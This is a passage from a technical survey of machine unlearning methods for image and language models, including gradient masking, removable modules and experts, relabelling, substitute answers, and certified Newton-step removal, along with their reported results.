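SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Its shortfall on general topics is the training slowdown, which Shilov and colleagues report as 5 percent in some places and 6 percent in others. The filtered models score above 100 percent because they used the same total computation but put more of it into general articles. SGTM's shortfall on general topics is therefore about 14 percent compared with the weak filter.

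Whether SGTM did better than the weak filter depends on what the request is meant to remove. If the request covers only the labelled biology articles, the weakly filtered model is the retrained reference. SGTM forgets more biology than that reference and falls well short of it on medicine and chemistry. If the request covers biology as a subject, the reference must also exclude the biology in other articles. SGTM's additional forgetting then counts in its favour, but nobody has trained that reference for comparison.

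Some operators would want to keep the full model for trusted users and release only the reduced one. With strict masking, the full model was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model would be after 15 percent of its training. Letting biology text update some of the shared weights made the full model considerably better at biology, and the deletion still caused strong forgetting. All these results are losses on models that Shilov and colleagues consider too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

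### Separate neurons for memorised text

Copyright and privacy requests often concern a particular text that a model can recite because it appeared many times in training. The operator wants to stop the model reciting the text but keep whatever the model learned from it about language in general. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried plain gradient masking. They repeated 100 children's stories 128 times among 20,000 others. They let the repeated stories update only a set of memorisation neurons, and the other stories update only the remaining neurons.

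This failed in two ways. Even with all its neurons in place, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model, because the general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation neurons made its predictions worse still, and this harm grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the harm from deletion to co-adaptation, in which the general neurons come to depend on the memorisation neurons because those neurons are active while the general neurons learn. For a simplified linear network, Ghosal and colleagues prove that deleting the memorisation neuron does not give the same model as training without the memorised example.

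Co-adaptation arises from the same arithmetic as absorption. In the two-parameter example, suppose that ordinary text also needs a + b = 1 and may update only b. If a is 0.75, training on ordinary text raises b no further than 0.25, so deleting a ruins predictions on that text. The remaining parameters do not learn what the removable part already supplies, which is useful for forget data but harmful for all other data.

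Ghosal and colleagues instead propose MemSinks, which lets every text update the shared neurons. In their small experiments, 70 percent of the MLP neurons are shared and always active, and the other 30 percent form a pool of "sinks". Each text has an identifier that switches on a fixed selection of about 30 percent of the pool whenever that text appears. The other sinks are off, so they neither contribute to the prediction nor receive updates. After training, the operator deletes the entire pool.

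The shared neurons are also trained on the repeated text and memorise some of it at each appearance, but updates from other texts then partly overwrite it. General patterns survive because many texts reinforce them, while the exact wording of one text is reinforced only by its own repetitions. A sink that is active for that text is off for about 70 percent of the others, so they overwrite much less of what it has learned. Once the sinks predict the text well, further repetitions produce little error and barely update the shared neurons, so what those neurons had memorised fades.

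In the test with 100 repeated stories, an ordinary model reached a loss close to zero on them. In the model with sinks, deleting the sinks raised the loss on these stories to about two thirds of the level in a model that had not memorised them. After the deletion, the model predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model did.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens of mostly web text, with some repeated stories mixed in. Deleting the sinks reduced memorisation without eliminating it, closing at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. On new stories, the models did at least as well as models that had seen each story only once.

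The method depends on recognising when a text is repeated. If the text gets a new identifier each time, its memory spreads over different sinks and none of them accumulates enough of it. MemSinks still isolated memorisation when up to 10 percent of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it did so much less well at 50 percent. An operator therefore needs to detect duplicates fairly reliably, including copies that differ slightly.

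The same researchers extended the idea in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, whose method, NULLs, can switch off one source at a time. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a separate source. Each article's title selects 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer, and 500 other neurons are always active. Two articles share on average only one or two of their 100 neurons. The model needs no separate module for each article because there are far more possible selections than articles.

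To forget an article, the operator replaces its selection with that of the most similar article. Facts found only in the forgotten article largely disappeared, while facts that other articles also contain remained, much as in a model retrained without the article. On four general benchmarks, NULLs averaged 56.0 percent and an ordinary model averaged 55.5 percent.

Switching a selection off leaves its weights in the model, so someone who has the weights and knows the selection rule could switch it back on. Setting the 100 neurons to zero would prevent that, but it would also affect other articles, because with six million articles, each neuron is shared by about 75,000. The operator also has to define the sources before training, and the method can't yet handle a request that covers parts of several sources.

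### Why masking was costly in one study and cheap in another

Gradient masking damaged Ghosal and colleagues' models, while Shilov and colleagues report a slowdown of only 5 or 6 percent. The two set-ups differ in several ways that could explain the gap, but nobody has run both on the same data.

The two studies also masked different text. Ghosal and colleagues withheld repeated stories from the general neurons and tested the model on stories of the same kind. Shilov and colleagues withheld biology and measured the slowdown on culture, geography and history, where biology articles help little. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, where biology helps more, SGTM reached only 62 percent.

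SGTM also restricts much less of the training than Ghosal and colleagues did when they assigned every example to one group of neurons or the other. In the Wikipedia test, 90 percent of the non-biology articles had no label and trained the whole network. The other 10 percent trained it with the forget parameters switched off, which counteracts co-adaptation, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' masked model was never trained without its memorisation neurons.

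The way the mask is implemented also affects the results. When Shilov and colleagues ran Cloud and colleagues' original version on Wikipedia, its final losses were roughly those the weakly filtered model had reached after only 20 percent of its training. They also tried a variant that, like MemSinks, lets all text update the attention heads and part of each MLP. It did better than SGTM on general topics but removed less biology for the same general performance. The variant had one removable region for all biology instead of separate sinks for individual texts, so this result is little evidence of how well MemSinks works for its intended purpose.

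### One removable module for each domain

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea from one removable part to several. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), is meant for a developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory, for example, and withhold it from everyone else. Each MLP layer gets one large core module and one small auxiliary module for each sensitive domain. The output of the layer is

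h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂ · E₂(h_in) + … + m_N · E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core module, and E₂ to E_N are the auxiliary modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. The operator removes a domain by switching off its module, or by deleting the module before releasing the weights.

Training follows two rules:

- **Text from a sensitive domain** runs through the core and that domain's module. The module always learns from it. The core and the other shared parameters learn from it only with a set probability, the "auxiliary spread".
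- **General text** always runs through the core and updates it. With another set probability, the "core robustness", a randomly chosen auxiliary module is switched on and learns as well.

The auxiliary spread deliberately lets some sensitive text reach the shared parameters. Roland and colleagues measure what this does with the compute ratio, which closely resembles the measure in the SGTM table. They record how the loss of an ordinary model, trained on all the data, falls during training. The compute ratio of another model is then

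(steps the ordinary model needed to reach the other model's loss) ÷ (steps in the ordinary model's full training)

If a model's virology loss equals the loss the ordinary model reached after 40,000 of its 100,000 training steps, its compute ratio on virology is 0.4. The ratio should be low for removed domains and close to 1 for everything else.

In a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. Varying the core robustness setting showed that the core and auxiliary modules can co-adapt. When an auxiliary module was always on during training on general text, the core became dependent on it, and the ratio with all modules off was only 0.79. When no auxiliary module was ever on during training on general text, the ratio was 0.98 for the core alone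 but 0.87 with a module added. Middle settings gave about 0.93 both with and without a module.

With four story topics as removable domains, GRAM came close to separately filtered models:

| Compute ratio on | GRAM | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Topics removed | 0.77 | 0.78 |

A filtered model that never saw the topic also scores about 0.77, so this ratio does not indicate weak removal. A model can learn from other stories most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens.

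Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, on the domains it kept and on those it removed.

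Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with larger datasets for larger models. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and for both methods the compute ratio on removed domains fell as models grew. They suggest that small models improve on any domain mainly by learning ordinary language, which they can also learn from general text, while larger models gain more from domain-specific knowledge, which a filtered model lacks.

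The trend should be read with some caution, partly because Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM's result on virology, the domain it kept, was so far off the trend that they treat it as an anomaly caused by their training settings. The falling ratio is also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models still predict the removed domains better than smaller ones do in absolute terms.

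GRAM saves computation only when a developer needs more than one version of a model, because one training run then replaces several. The comparison covered four domains and five versions of the model, one with no sensitive domain and four with one domain each. Filtering needs a separate training run for each version, while GRAM produces all five in one run that takes the same computation as training an ordinary model. The saving is therefore fivefold, and it would grow with more versions. Four modules give 16 versions, because GRAM's modules also work in combination.

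Besides filtering, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with adapters like those in the previous section. They trained one model on general text only and then added a small adapter for each domain. This took as much computation as GRAM and did about as well at every size, so a developer with complete labels can get much the same result without gradient routing. However, the adapters did worse when several were active at once, while GRAM's modules did not.

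The methods differed more clearly when labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the data when training models with 400 million parameters. GRAM trained on unlabelled text with every module on, while filtering and the adapter method treated it as general text. The compute ratio on removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the other two. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, with a ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference on removed domains to absorption, though they have not tested that explanation directly. They also hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual or disguised examples, which may resemble the labelled ones less and be harder to absorb.

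Roland and colleagues worked with researchers at the AI company Anthropic. When the results appeared in July 2026, Anthropic had not applied GRAM to its production models. The researchers do not yet know how well the separation would persist through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

All the methods above have to be in place before training starts. REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), which Jin and colleagues presented in October 2026 in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. It moves hazardous knowledge into new experts and then removes them:

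1. The operator runs hazardous and general text through the model and counts how often the router picks each expert. In every layer, the eight experts that hazardous text favours most, relative to general text, serve as templates. The operator copies them to make eight new removable experts and scales down the originals to weaken what they hold.
2. The operator trains the model further on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the original ones, with the new experts switched off. The router learns from both, and two extra loss terms push it to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. The attention layers and other shared parameters stay frozen.
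3. The operator deletes the new experts.
4. A light RMU edit disturbs the remaining model's internal activations on hazardous text.

The last step is necessary because the original experts and the frozen parameters keep part of the hazardous knowledge. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons, on which guessing scores 25 percent. The last two columns give scores on MMLU, the broad exam, before and after the whole procedure.

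| Model | WMDP-Bio, original | After deleting the experts | After the RMU edit too | MMLU, original | MMLU, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 74.3% | 68.7% |

Deleting the experts removed about a third of the accuracy above guessing on Qwen3.5 and about a sixth on Gemma 4. The RMU edit removed most of the rest. REX therefore belongs to both the data-driven and model-driven families, though judged by these scores alone, the model-driven step removes more of the accuracy.

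The new experts do hold usable knowledge, however. When Jin and colleagues put them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model, its score rose from 32.4 to 80.8 percent. Which experts are deleted also matters. In Intern-S2, before the RMU edit, deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 64.3 percent, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it essentially unchanged at 78.9 percent.

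Biology and health questions make up 15 percent of MMLU but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the drop in its score. In a parallel test with cybersecurity, the side effects were sometimes worse. On Gemma 4, putting the removable experts back raised the score on hazardous knowledge by 9.5 points, from 29.4 to 38.9 percent. It raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by the same amount, so those experts also held general ability.

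Jin and colleagues also used the removable experts when training the model on instructions, as a developer would before release. They put the experts back so that updates related to hazardous topics would mostly change those experts, then deleted them again after training. On Qwen3.5, the resulting model scored 42.8 percent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 63.0 percent when they did the same training without putting the experts back. They compared REX with nine methods that edit a trained model, but not with a model trained on filtered data, so it is unknown how close REX comes to the retrained reference.

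## How does further training on altered labels or examples make a model forget?

Data modification works on an ordinary trained network, so it needs no preparation before the original training. The operator briefly trains the model further on altered examples, which teach it a different answer. Mixing in retain data usually limits the damage to everything else.

### Random relabelling

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, replace every label in an unwanted class with a random wrong one. To remove individual examples, they replace each one with a few copies, each with a random wrong label. They then continue training on the modified dataset.

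One test of this used CIFAR-100 and ResNet18, a standard image network. After ten further passes over the retain set alone, accuracy on the class to be removed was still about 40 percent. With random labels, accuracy on that class was very low after two passes and almost zero after five, while accuracy on the other classes stayed high. A second test deleted a set of individual examples. Membership inference classified 97 percent of them as training data before unlearning and none after one pass with random labels.

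The attack would probably flag some of these examples by mistake even in a model that had never trained on them, so zero is not necessarily the right score. Xu and colleagues also warn that relabelling only confuses the link between examples and outputs, so the parameters may still contain information about each example.

### Overshooting the retrained reference

Suppose a ten-class model gives an image to be forgotten a 0.99 probability of being a cat, its true class, and divides the other 0.01 equally among the remaining classes. The operator relabels the image "truck". The usual classification loss is the negative natural logarithm of the label's probability, here −ln(0.0011), or about 6.8. Gradient descent on this loss pushes down the score of every class except "truck" in proportion to that class's current probability. The push against "cat" is strong at first and disappears only as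 its probability approaches zero.

A model retrained on only the retain set might still give "cat" a probability of 0.8, because it learned from the other cats in that set. When the relabelled model's probability for "cat" has fallen to 0.8, its probability for "truck" has risen to about 0.19 and the loss is still about 1.7, so training continues. The operator can't know to stop at 0.8 without the retrained model, which unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

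If further training makes the model fail on a deleted image while it still recognises similar photographs, anyone who tests them together can tell that the image was deleted. Researchers call this the Streisand effect.

*An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports results for removing CIFAR-100's pictures of babies. A model retrained without them still classified 93.2 percent of them correctly, while an unlearned model classified only about 0.6 percent correctly. The retrained model's result is possible only if other training pictures, such as those of older people, had the same label. The membership test scored 77.4 percent against the retrained model and 0.9 percent against the unlearned one, a difference that would itself reveal the deletion. The paper's table calls the unlearning method "Amnesiac", a name that other papers use both for relabelling and for the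 subtraction method described below.

Overshooting matters mainly when the forget set contains ordinary examples of a class that the model keeps. If the forget set is a whole class, the reference was not trained on that class and also scores zero on it. The reference also scores low on a mislabelled example, such as the cat labelled "chair".

*Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) blends each forget image with part of a retained image and gives the result the retained image's label. The blended image therefore contains some real evidence for its new label.

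### Subtracting stored updates

Graves and colleagues present a second, separate method under the name "amnesiac unlearning". During training, the operator records which examples were in each batch and saves the parameter update from every batch that might matter later. To delete data, the operator computes

w_new = w_old − (sum of the updates from all batches that contained forget data)

This method uses no random labels, unlike the combined procedure that Li and colleagues describe. Further training can follow the subtraction, but only to repair the model. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Attack and Reset for Unlearning*, credit Graves and colleagues with gradient ascent, but neither of the methods Graves and colleagues propose is gradient ascent.

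In the membership test, subtraction cut the attack's success from 97 percent to zero without further training. It was less effective at removing a whole class. After Graves and colleagues subtracted the digit 3 from a model of handwritten digits, an attack that reconstructs a typical image of a class still produced dark pictures that hinted at the digit's shape. The pictures became almost unrecognisable after five to ten more passes of training on the other digits.

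Subtraction also undoes what the model learned from every other example in the affected batches. When Graves and colleagues removed up to 1 percent of the batches, accuracy stayed close to the original. It fell quickly beyond that, although a little fine-tuning restored it. With 50,000 images in batches of 64, each pass has 782 batches, so deleting eight images from different batches is enough to affect about 1 percent of them.

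The usual criticism of this method is that it needs too much storage, because each saved update is as large as the model. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, or roughly 45 megabytes, so saving every update from ten such passes would take about 350 gigabytes. Graves and colleagues reply that storage usually costs less than retraining and that an operator can save only the updates involving data that people may ask to have removed. They recommend relabelling to anyone still concerned about storage. When Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) reproduced the method in *Boundary Unlearning*, saving the updates doubled the original training time.

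Relabelling does not require the stored updates, but the operator has to keep using the data that someone has asked it to erase. Graves and colleagues consider this acceptable because European law allows up to a month for erasure.

### Learned noise in place of the deleted class

Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, remove a class without using any of its images:

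1. The operator freezes the model and starts from an image of random noise. Gradient steps change the noise, not the model, to make the loss for the unwanted class as large as possible. A penalty keeps the pixel values from growing too large.
2. In the "impair" step, the model trains for one pass on copies of this noise, labelled as the unwanted class, together with a small sample of retain data. The learning rate is high.
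3. In the "repair" step, the model trains for one pass on the retain sample alone.

The noise is roughly the opposite of what the model associates with the class. Training the model to label this noise as that class overwrites the weights that used to recognise the real images.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, accuracy on the removed class fell from 81 percent to zero. The procedure took less than 4 seconds, compared with 617 seconds for retraining. Accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 77.9 to 71.1 percent, while the retrained model scored 78.3 percent on those classes. Tarun and colleagues acknowledge that the method trades accuracy for speed.

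They also ran a relearning test, counting the passes of further training needed to regain the original accuracy on the removed class. Their model needed 90 passes and the retrained model 77, so it relearned the class no faster than a new model could learn it. When they removed two classes from another network, it relearned them faster than the retrained model, in 74 passes compared with more than 100. Faces were harder to remove. A vision transformer that had unlearned 20 people still recognised 26 percent of their pictures.

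The method can only forget whole classes. Tarun and colleagues exclude random sets of examples from its scope because making noise for particular examples would require looking at them. *MUBox* (2025) describes a successor, GKT, that also replaces the retain data with generated noise and so needs no original data, but it too can only forget whole classes.

### Moving the decision boundary

Chen and colleagues studied how an image model retrained without one class classifies pictures from that class. The model assigned most of them to particular classes that resemble the missing one, and many lay close to the boundary between classes. Training on random labels instead pushes the pictures toward arbitrary classes, which also disturbs the boundaries between the classes the model should keep.

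Their first method, boundary shrink, gives each forget image the label of a nearby wrong class. To find it, the operator changes the image x by one large step in the direction that raises the loss,

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

and takes the original model's prediction for x′ as the new label. Their second method, boundary expanding, skips the search. The operator adds an eleventh output to a ten-class network, trains the forget images to use it, and then deletes that output.

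These are their results for removing one class from CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy on the forget set | Test accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 85.7% |
| Further training on the retain set only | 0.2% | 86.5% |
| Random labels | 10.4% | 81.8% |
| Boundary shrink | 5.9% | 83.1% |
| Boundary expanding | 9.0% | 81.1% |
| Update subtraction | 0% | 81.5% |

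Further training on the retain set looks best by these measures, but a membership attack still succeeded on a large share of the forget set. On that attack, both boundary methods gave results much closer to the retrained model's. Boundary shrinking was 4.8 times as fast as retraining, and boundary expanding was 29.7 times as fast. Random labels made the model far more uncertain about the forget images than the retrained model was, so those images stood out.

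Boundary shrink makes the wrong answers more natural, but they are still wrong. That suits a deleted class but not the single cat photograph, which the reference would still classify correctly. *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) relabelled a subset of eye photographs, selected by the height of the eye opening, to the nearest wrong class. The model then misclassified images of patients with thyroid eye disease, as intended, along with a few other images near the old boundary.

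### Protecting the rest of the model

The other common criticism of data modification is that it lowers accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained only on the relabelled forget set, so some of the accuracy losses in their table may come from leaving out retain data. *CovarNav* protects accuracy on the other classes even when the original data is unavailable. It reconstructs stand-in training images from the model, gives each forget image its most probable wrong label, and removes the part of each update that would change the model's outputs on the stand-ins.

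*Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concepts Inference and Data Poisoning* (2024) reports a much smaller loss of accuracy on retained classes than the earlier methods. Over four successive class removals, accuracy on the retained CIFAR classes changed by less than one percentage point, and average accuracy on the removed classes never exceeded 0.6 percent.

Altering labels may sometimes be unnecessary. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) compares ways of repairing image models trained on partly mislabelled data. Simple fine-tuning was competitive for most errors in which the image's true class was one the model knew. For images that belonged to none of the model's classes, imitating the retrained model could be counterproductive. On 310,000 food photographs, unlearning took 41 minutes and retraining took 422. All these tests used ResNet18, so they provide little evidence of how much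 time unlearning would save on larger networks.

### Substitute text for language models

In a language model, every token of a text is a label that the model learns to predict from the tokens before it. Most of these labels reflect general knowledge of English, so changing them at random would damage the model. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, changed them selectively to make Llama2-7B forget the Harry Potter books:

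1. GPT-4 read passages from the books and listed distinctive terms with generic replacements, about 1,500 in all. "Hogwarts", for example, became "Mystic Academy".
2. The original model read the text with these replacements and scored every possible next token at each position.
3. Eldan and Russinovich trained a second copy of the model further on the books. If a token's score was higher in this copy, they took it to be specific to the books and lowered its score:

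   v_generic = v_original − 5 · max(0, v_second − v_original)

4. The token with the highest resulting score became the new label at that position. They then fine-tuned the original model on the books' real text with these labels.

The training text contained "Harry" and "Hermione", but the model learned to continue it as if these were ordinary names. The probability it assigned to "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero in 120 training steps.

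The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original training. On 300 test prompts, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. General ability declined slightly, for example from 57.7 to 55.7 percent on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. Without the second copy of the model, fine-tuning could match the familiarity score only with larger losses on most of the general tests.

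The model retained some knowledge of the books. Eldan and Russinovich found that it still named Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools, and they released the model so that others could look for more examples. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that it readily gave facts about the books when asked in Russian. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) concludes that removing knowledge of Harry Potter is harder than Eldan and Russinovich had reported. Eldan and Russinovich also doubted that the method would transfer easily to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names to replace.

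### Substitute answers and refusals

For question-and-answer data, the operator can replace whole answers. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ask the model itself to write five plausible but false answers to each forget question. Their method, AltPO, then trains the model to prefer these to the original answer. For an answer y, let r(y) be the logarithm of its probability now divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss on a forget question is

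−(2/β) · log σ(β · [r(substitute) − r(original)])

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the substitute becomes more likely and the original less likely. An ordinary loss on retain data protects the rest.

AltPO was tested on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about 200 invented authors, by using it to remove a tenth of the authors from a Llama2-7B model. Forget quality in the table is the p-value of a test that compares the relative probabilities the unlearned and retrained models assign to true and false answers. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference.

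| Model | Forget quality | Sensible answers to forget questions | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1.0 | 100% | 0.62 |
| Trained to prefer "I don't know" | 0.37 | 65% | 0.59 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 86% | 0.62 |
| AltPO without the penalty on the original answer | about 0 | 95% | 0.61 |

In the last row, substitute answers alone did not make the model forget. A simpler version that Mekala and colleagues describe as close to Eldan and Russinovich's approach failed the same test. The penalty on the original answer is therefore essential. Model-driven methods such as NPO use a similar penalty without a substitute answer. The substitutes mainly keep the model's replies sensible. These results come from ordinary questions, which a model can withstand more easily than deliberate attempts to recover the facts.

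Refusals can overshoot in the same way as wrong image labels. A model that had never seen the invented authors would probably make up an answer, so a model that refuses only when asked about them reveals what its operator removed. Substitute answers avoid this, but they train the model to state falsehoods. Using several substitutes per question makes the model less confident in any one of them. With five, its average confidence in its answers was 0.78, compared with 0.89 for the retrained model. Mekala and colleagues leave the operator to decide whether a model should make up an answer, as the retrained model would, or say that it does not know.

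## How is a parameter change that cancels data's influence calculated?

Data modification methods find the new parameters through further training, while influence-based, Fisher-based and gradient-based methods calculate how the parameters should change. For simple models, this calculation is accurate enough to support a mathematical guarantee. Its assumptions fail in deep networks, so researchers have to choose between adding heavy noise and giving up the guarantee.

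### The Newton removal step

The calculation uses the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian is a table with one row and one column per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which one parameter's gradient changes as another parameter increases. With a single parameter, the Hessian is one number, the curvature of the loss.

Suppose training has reached the lowest point of the total loss on all the data. The total gradient there is zero, so the gradient on the retain set, g_R, and the gradient on the forget set, g_F, cancel each other:

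g_R = −g_F

If the parameters change by a small amount Δ, the retain-set gradient becomes roughly g_R + H_R · Δ, where H_R is the Hessian on the retain set. At the retrained optimum this gradient is zero. Solving for Δ gives

w_new = w_old + H_R⁻¹ · g_F

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian H_R⁻¹ is the many-parameter version of dividing by the curvature. The formula is one step of Newton's method, a standard way to find the lowest point of a function.

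A model that learns the mean of its data shows the step at work. The data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number y is ½(w − y)². The fitted value is the mean, 4. The gradient on each number is w − y, so the number 10 has a gradient of −6. Each number adds 1 to the curvature, so the three retained numbers have a curvature of 3. Removing the 10 gives

w_new = 4 + (1/3) · (−6) = 2

which is exactly the mean of 1, 2 and 3. As *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) notes, the Newton step is exact for squared error, because the curvature is the same everywhere.

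With other losses the curvature changes along the way, and the step misses the retrained optimum slightly. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, give a limit on the miss. If the curvature is at least λ in every direction, it becomes

error ≤ M/(2λ) · (distance between the old and retrained optima)²

where M limits how fast the Hessian can change. Deleting k of n examples moves the optimum by at most about kL/(nλ), where L limits the gradient of any single example. The error is therefore at most k²L²M/(2n²λ³), the bound used in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*. With L = M = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, deleting one example leaves an error of at most 0.0005. Deleting ten at once leaves up to 0.05, a hundred times as much.

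### The influence-function shortcut

Influence functions come from statistics and estimate how a fitted model responds when one example counts slightly less. The usual version uses the Hessian of all the data, H_D. In the example above, H_D is 4, so removing the 10 gives

w_new = 4 + (1/4) · (−6) = 2.5

The correct answer is 2. The shortcut is wrong because it calculates the rate of change for a tiny reduction in the example's weight, then applies that same rate until the weight reaches zero. Halving the weight of the 10 moves the true optimum from 4 to 3.14, while the shortcut predicts 3.25. The gap widens as the remaining weight is removed.

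The shortcut causes little error when removing one example among thousands, because the two Hessians are almost identical, but it can make far too small a change when the forget set is large. For example, if an operator removes half the data from a model that estimates a mean, H_D is twice H_R, and the shortcut makes only half the necessary change.

The shortcut is still attractive because an operator can compute H_D once, before any deletion request arrives, and reuse it. Papers don't always distinguish the two versions. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) restates the method of Guo and colleagues with the Hessian of all the data, but Guo and colleagues use the Hessian of the retained data.

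### Certified removal

After a Newton step, the retain-set gradient is usually small but not zero. A fully retrained model would have a gradient of exactly zero, so anyone with the retain set could compute this gradient and detect the deletion.

Guo and colleagues hide this leftover with the random term they add to the training loss. Before training, the operator draws a random vector b and adds b · w to the loss, which is the sum of each parameter multiplied by its own random number. At the lowest point of this altered loss, the gradient of the original loss is −b instead of zero. After a Newton removal step, it is −b plus the leftover. If b is large compared with the leftover, an observer who doesn't know b cannot reliably tell these two gradients apart.

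Suppose the leftover gradient has length at most r, and each entry of b comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = c · r / ε

The removal then satisfies the (ε, δ) condition with δ = 1.5 · e^(−c²/2). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, c is about 4.9, so σ must be about 4.9 times the limit on the leftover.

The leftovers of successive deletions add up. If the noise can mask a total of 0.01 and each deletion may leave up to 0.001, the operator can make ten deletions before having to retrain with a new b. Raising σ allows more deletions but moves the model further from the best fit to its data.

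The guarantee requires that the loss be strongly convex, that training reach the lowest point of the loss, that the Hessian not change too quickly, and that b stay secret. For linear classifiers, an operator can make the loss strongly convex by adding a penalty on large parameters. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) still assumes convexity to guarantee a single minimum. According to the paper, its results should extend to some non-convex losses, possibly with stricter limits on how much data an operator can remove.

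Other certified methods add noise to the finished parameters, as Descent-to-Delete does after its gradient steps. The required standard deviation is then

σ = (error/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

With the same ε and δ, the error of 0.0005 calculated above needs noise of about 0.0024 per parameter, and the error of 0.05 needs about 0.24. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* reduces the noise by using the curvature of the actual retain set, whereas earlier methods had to allow for the worst possible dataset.

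Several 2026 papers deal with cases in which a single Newton step is too inaccurate:

- If the removed data is not a random sample, the optimum can move much further than usual. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* studies this case, in which ordinary Newton certificates weaken.
- *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves fast convergence for Newton-type methods even when the old and retrained optima are far apart. It relies on a convex penalty on the parameters, and it shapes the noise to the Hessian instead of adding the same amount in every direction.
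- *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) covers a series of deletions. The operator either starts each update from a hidden, noise-free model or keeps no such model and starts from the last published one.

### Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix

A deep network's Hessian takes a lot of computation and may have no usable inverse. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) replaces it with the Fisher information matrix. To build this matrix, the operator runs retained examples through the network, samples labels from its predictions and computes the gradient of each label's log-probability. The entry for each pair of parameters is the average product of their gradients. This method needs only first derivatives, and the matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

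The full method combines a Newton step on the retain set with noise. However, the Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so Golatkar and colleagues kept only its diagonal, one number per parameter. They found the diagonal too inaccurate for the Newton step but good enough to shape the noise. In their experiments on deep networks they therefore dropped the step and only added noise:

w_new = w_old + s · F^(−1/4) · n

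where F is the diagonal Fisher matrix on the retain set, n is standard normal noise and s sets the overall strength. A parameter with a Fisher value of 16 gets half as much noise as a parameter with a value of 1. The noise is therefore greatest in parameters that matter little for the retain set, which may still hold information about the forget set. Because nothing moves the parameters towards the retrained ones, the method works only if the two sets were already close.

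One test removed the influence of 100 images of a single class from a small CIFAR-10 network pretrained on CIFAR-100. A variant of the method found the noise by optimisation, adding as much as possible while limiting the rise in the retain-set loss.

| Model | Error on the forget set | Error on the retain set | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.4% |
| Retrained reference | 19.3% | 0% | 14.6% |
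| Fisher noise | 23.3% | 8.0% | 19.8% |
| Optimised noise | 6.3% | 8.8% | 20.9% |

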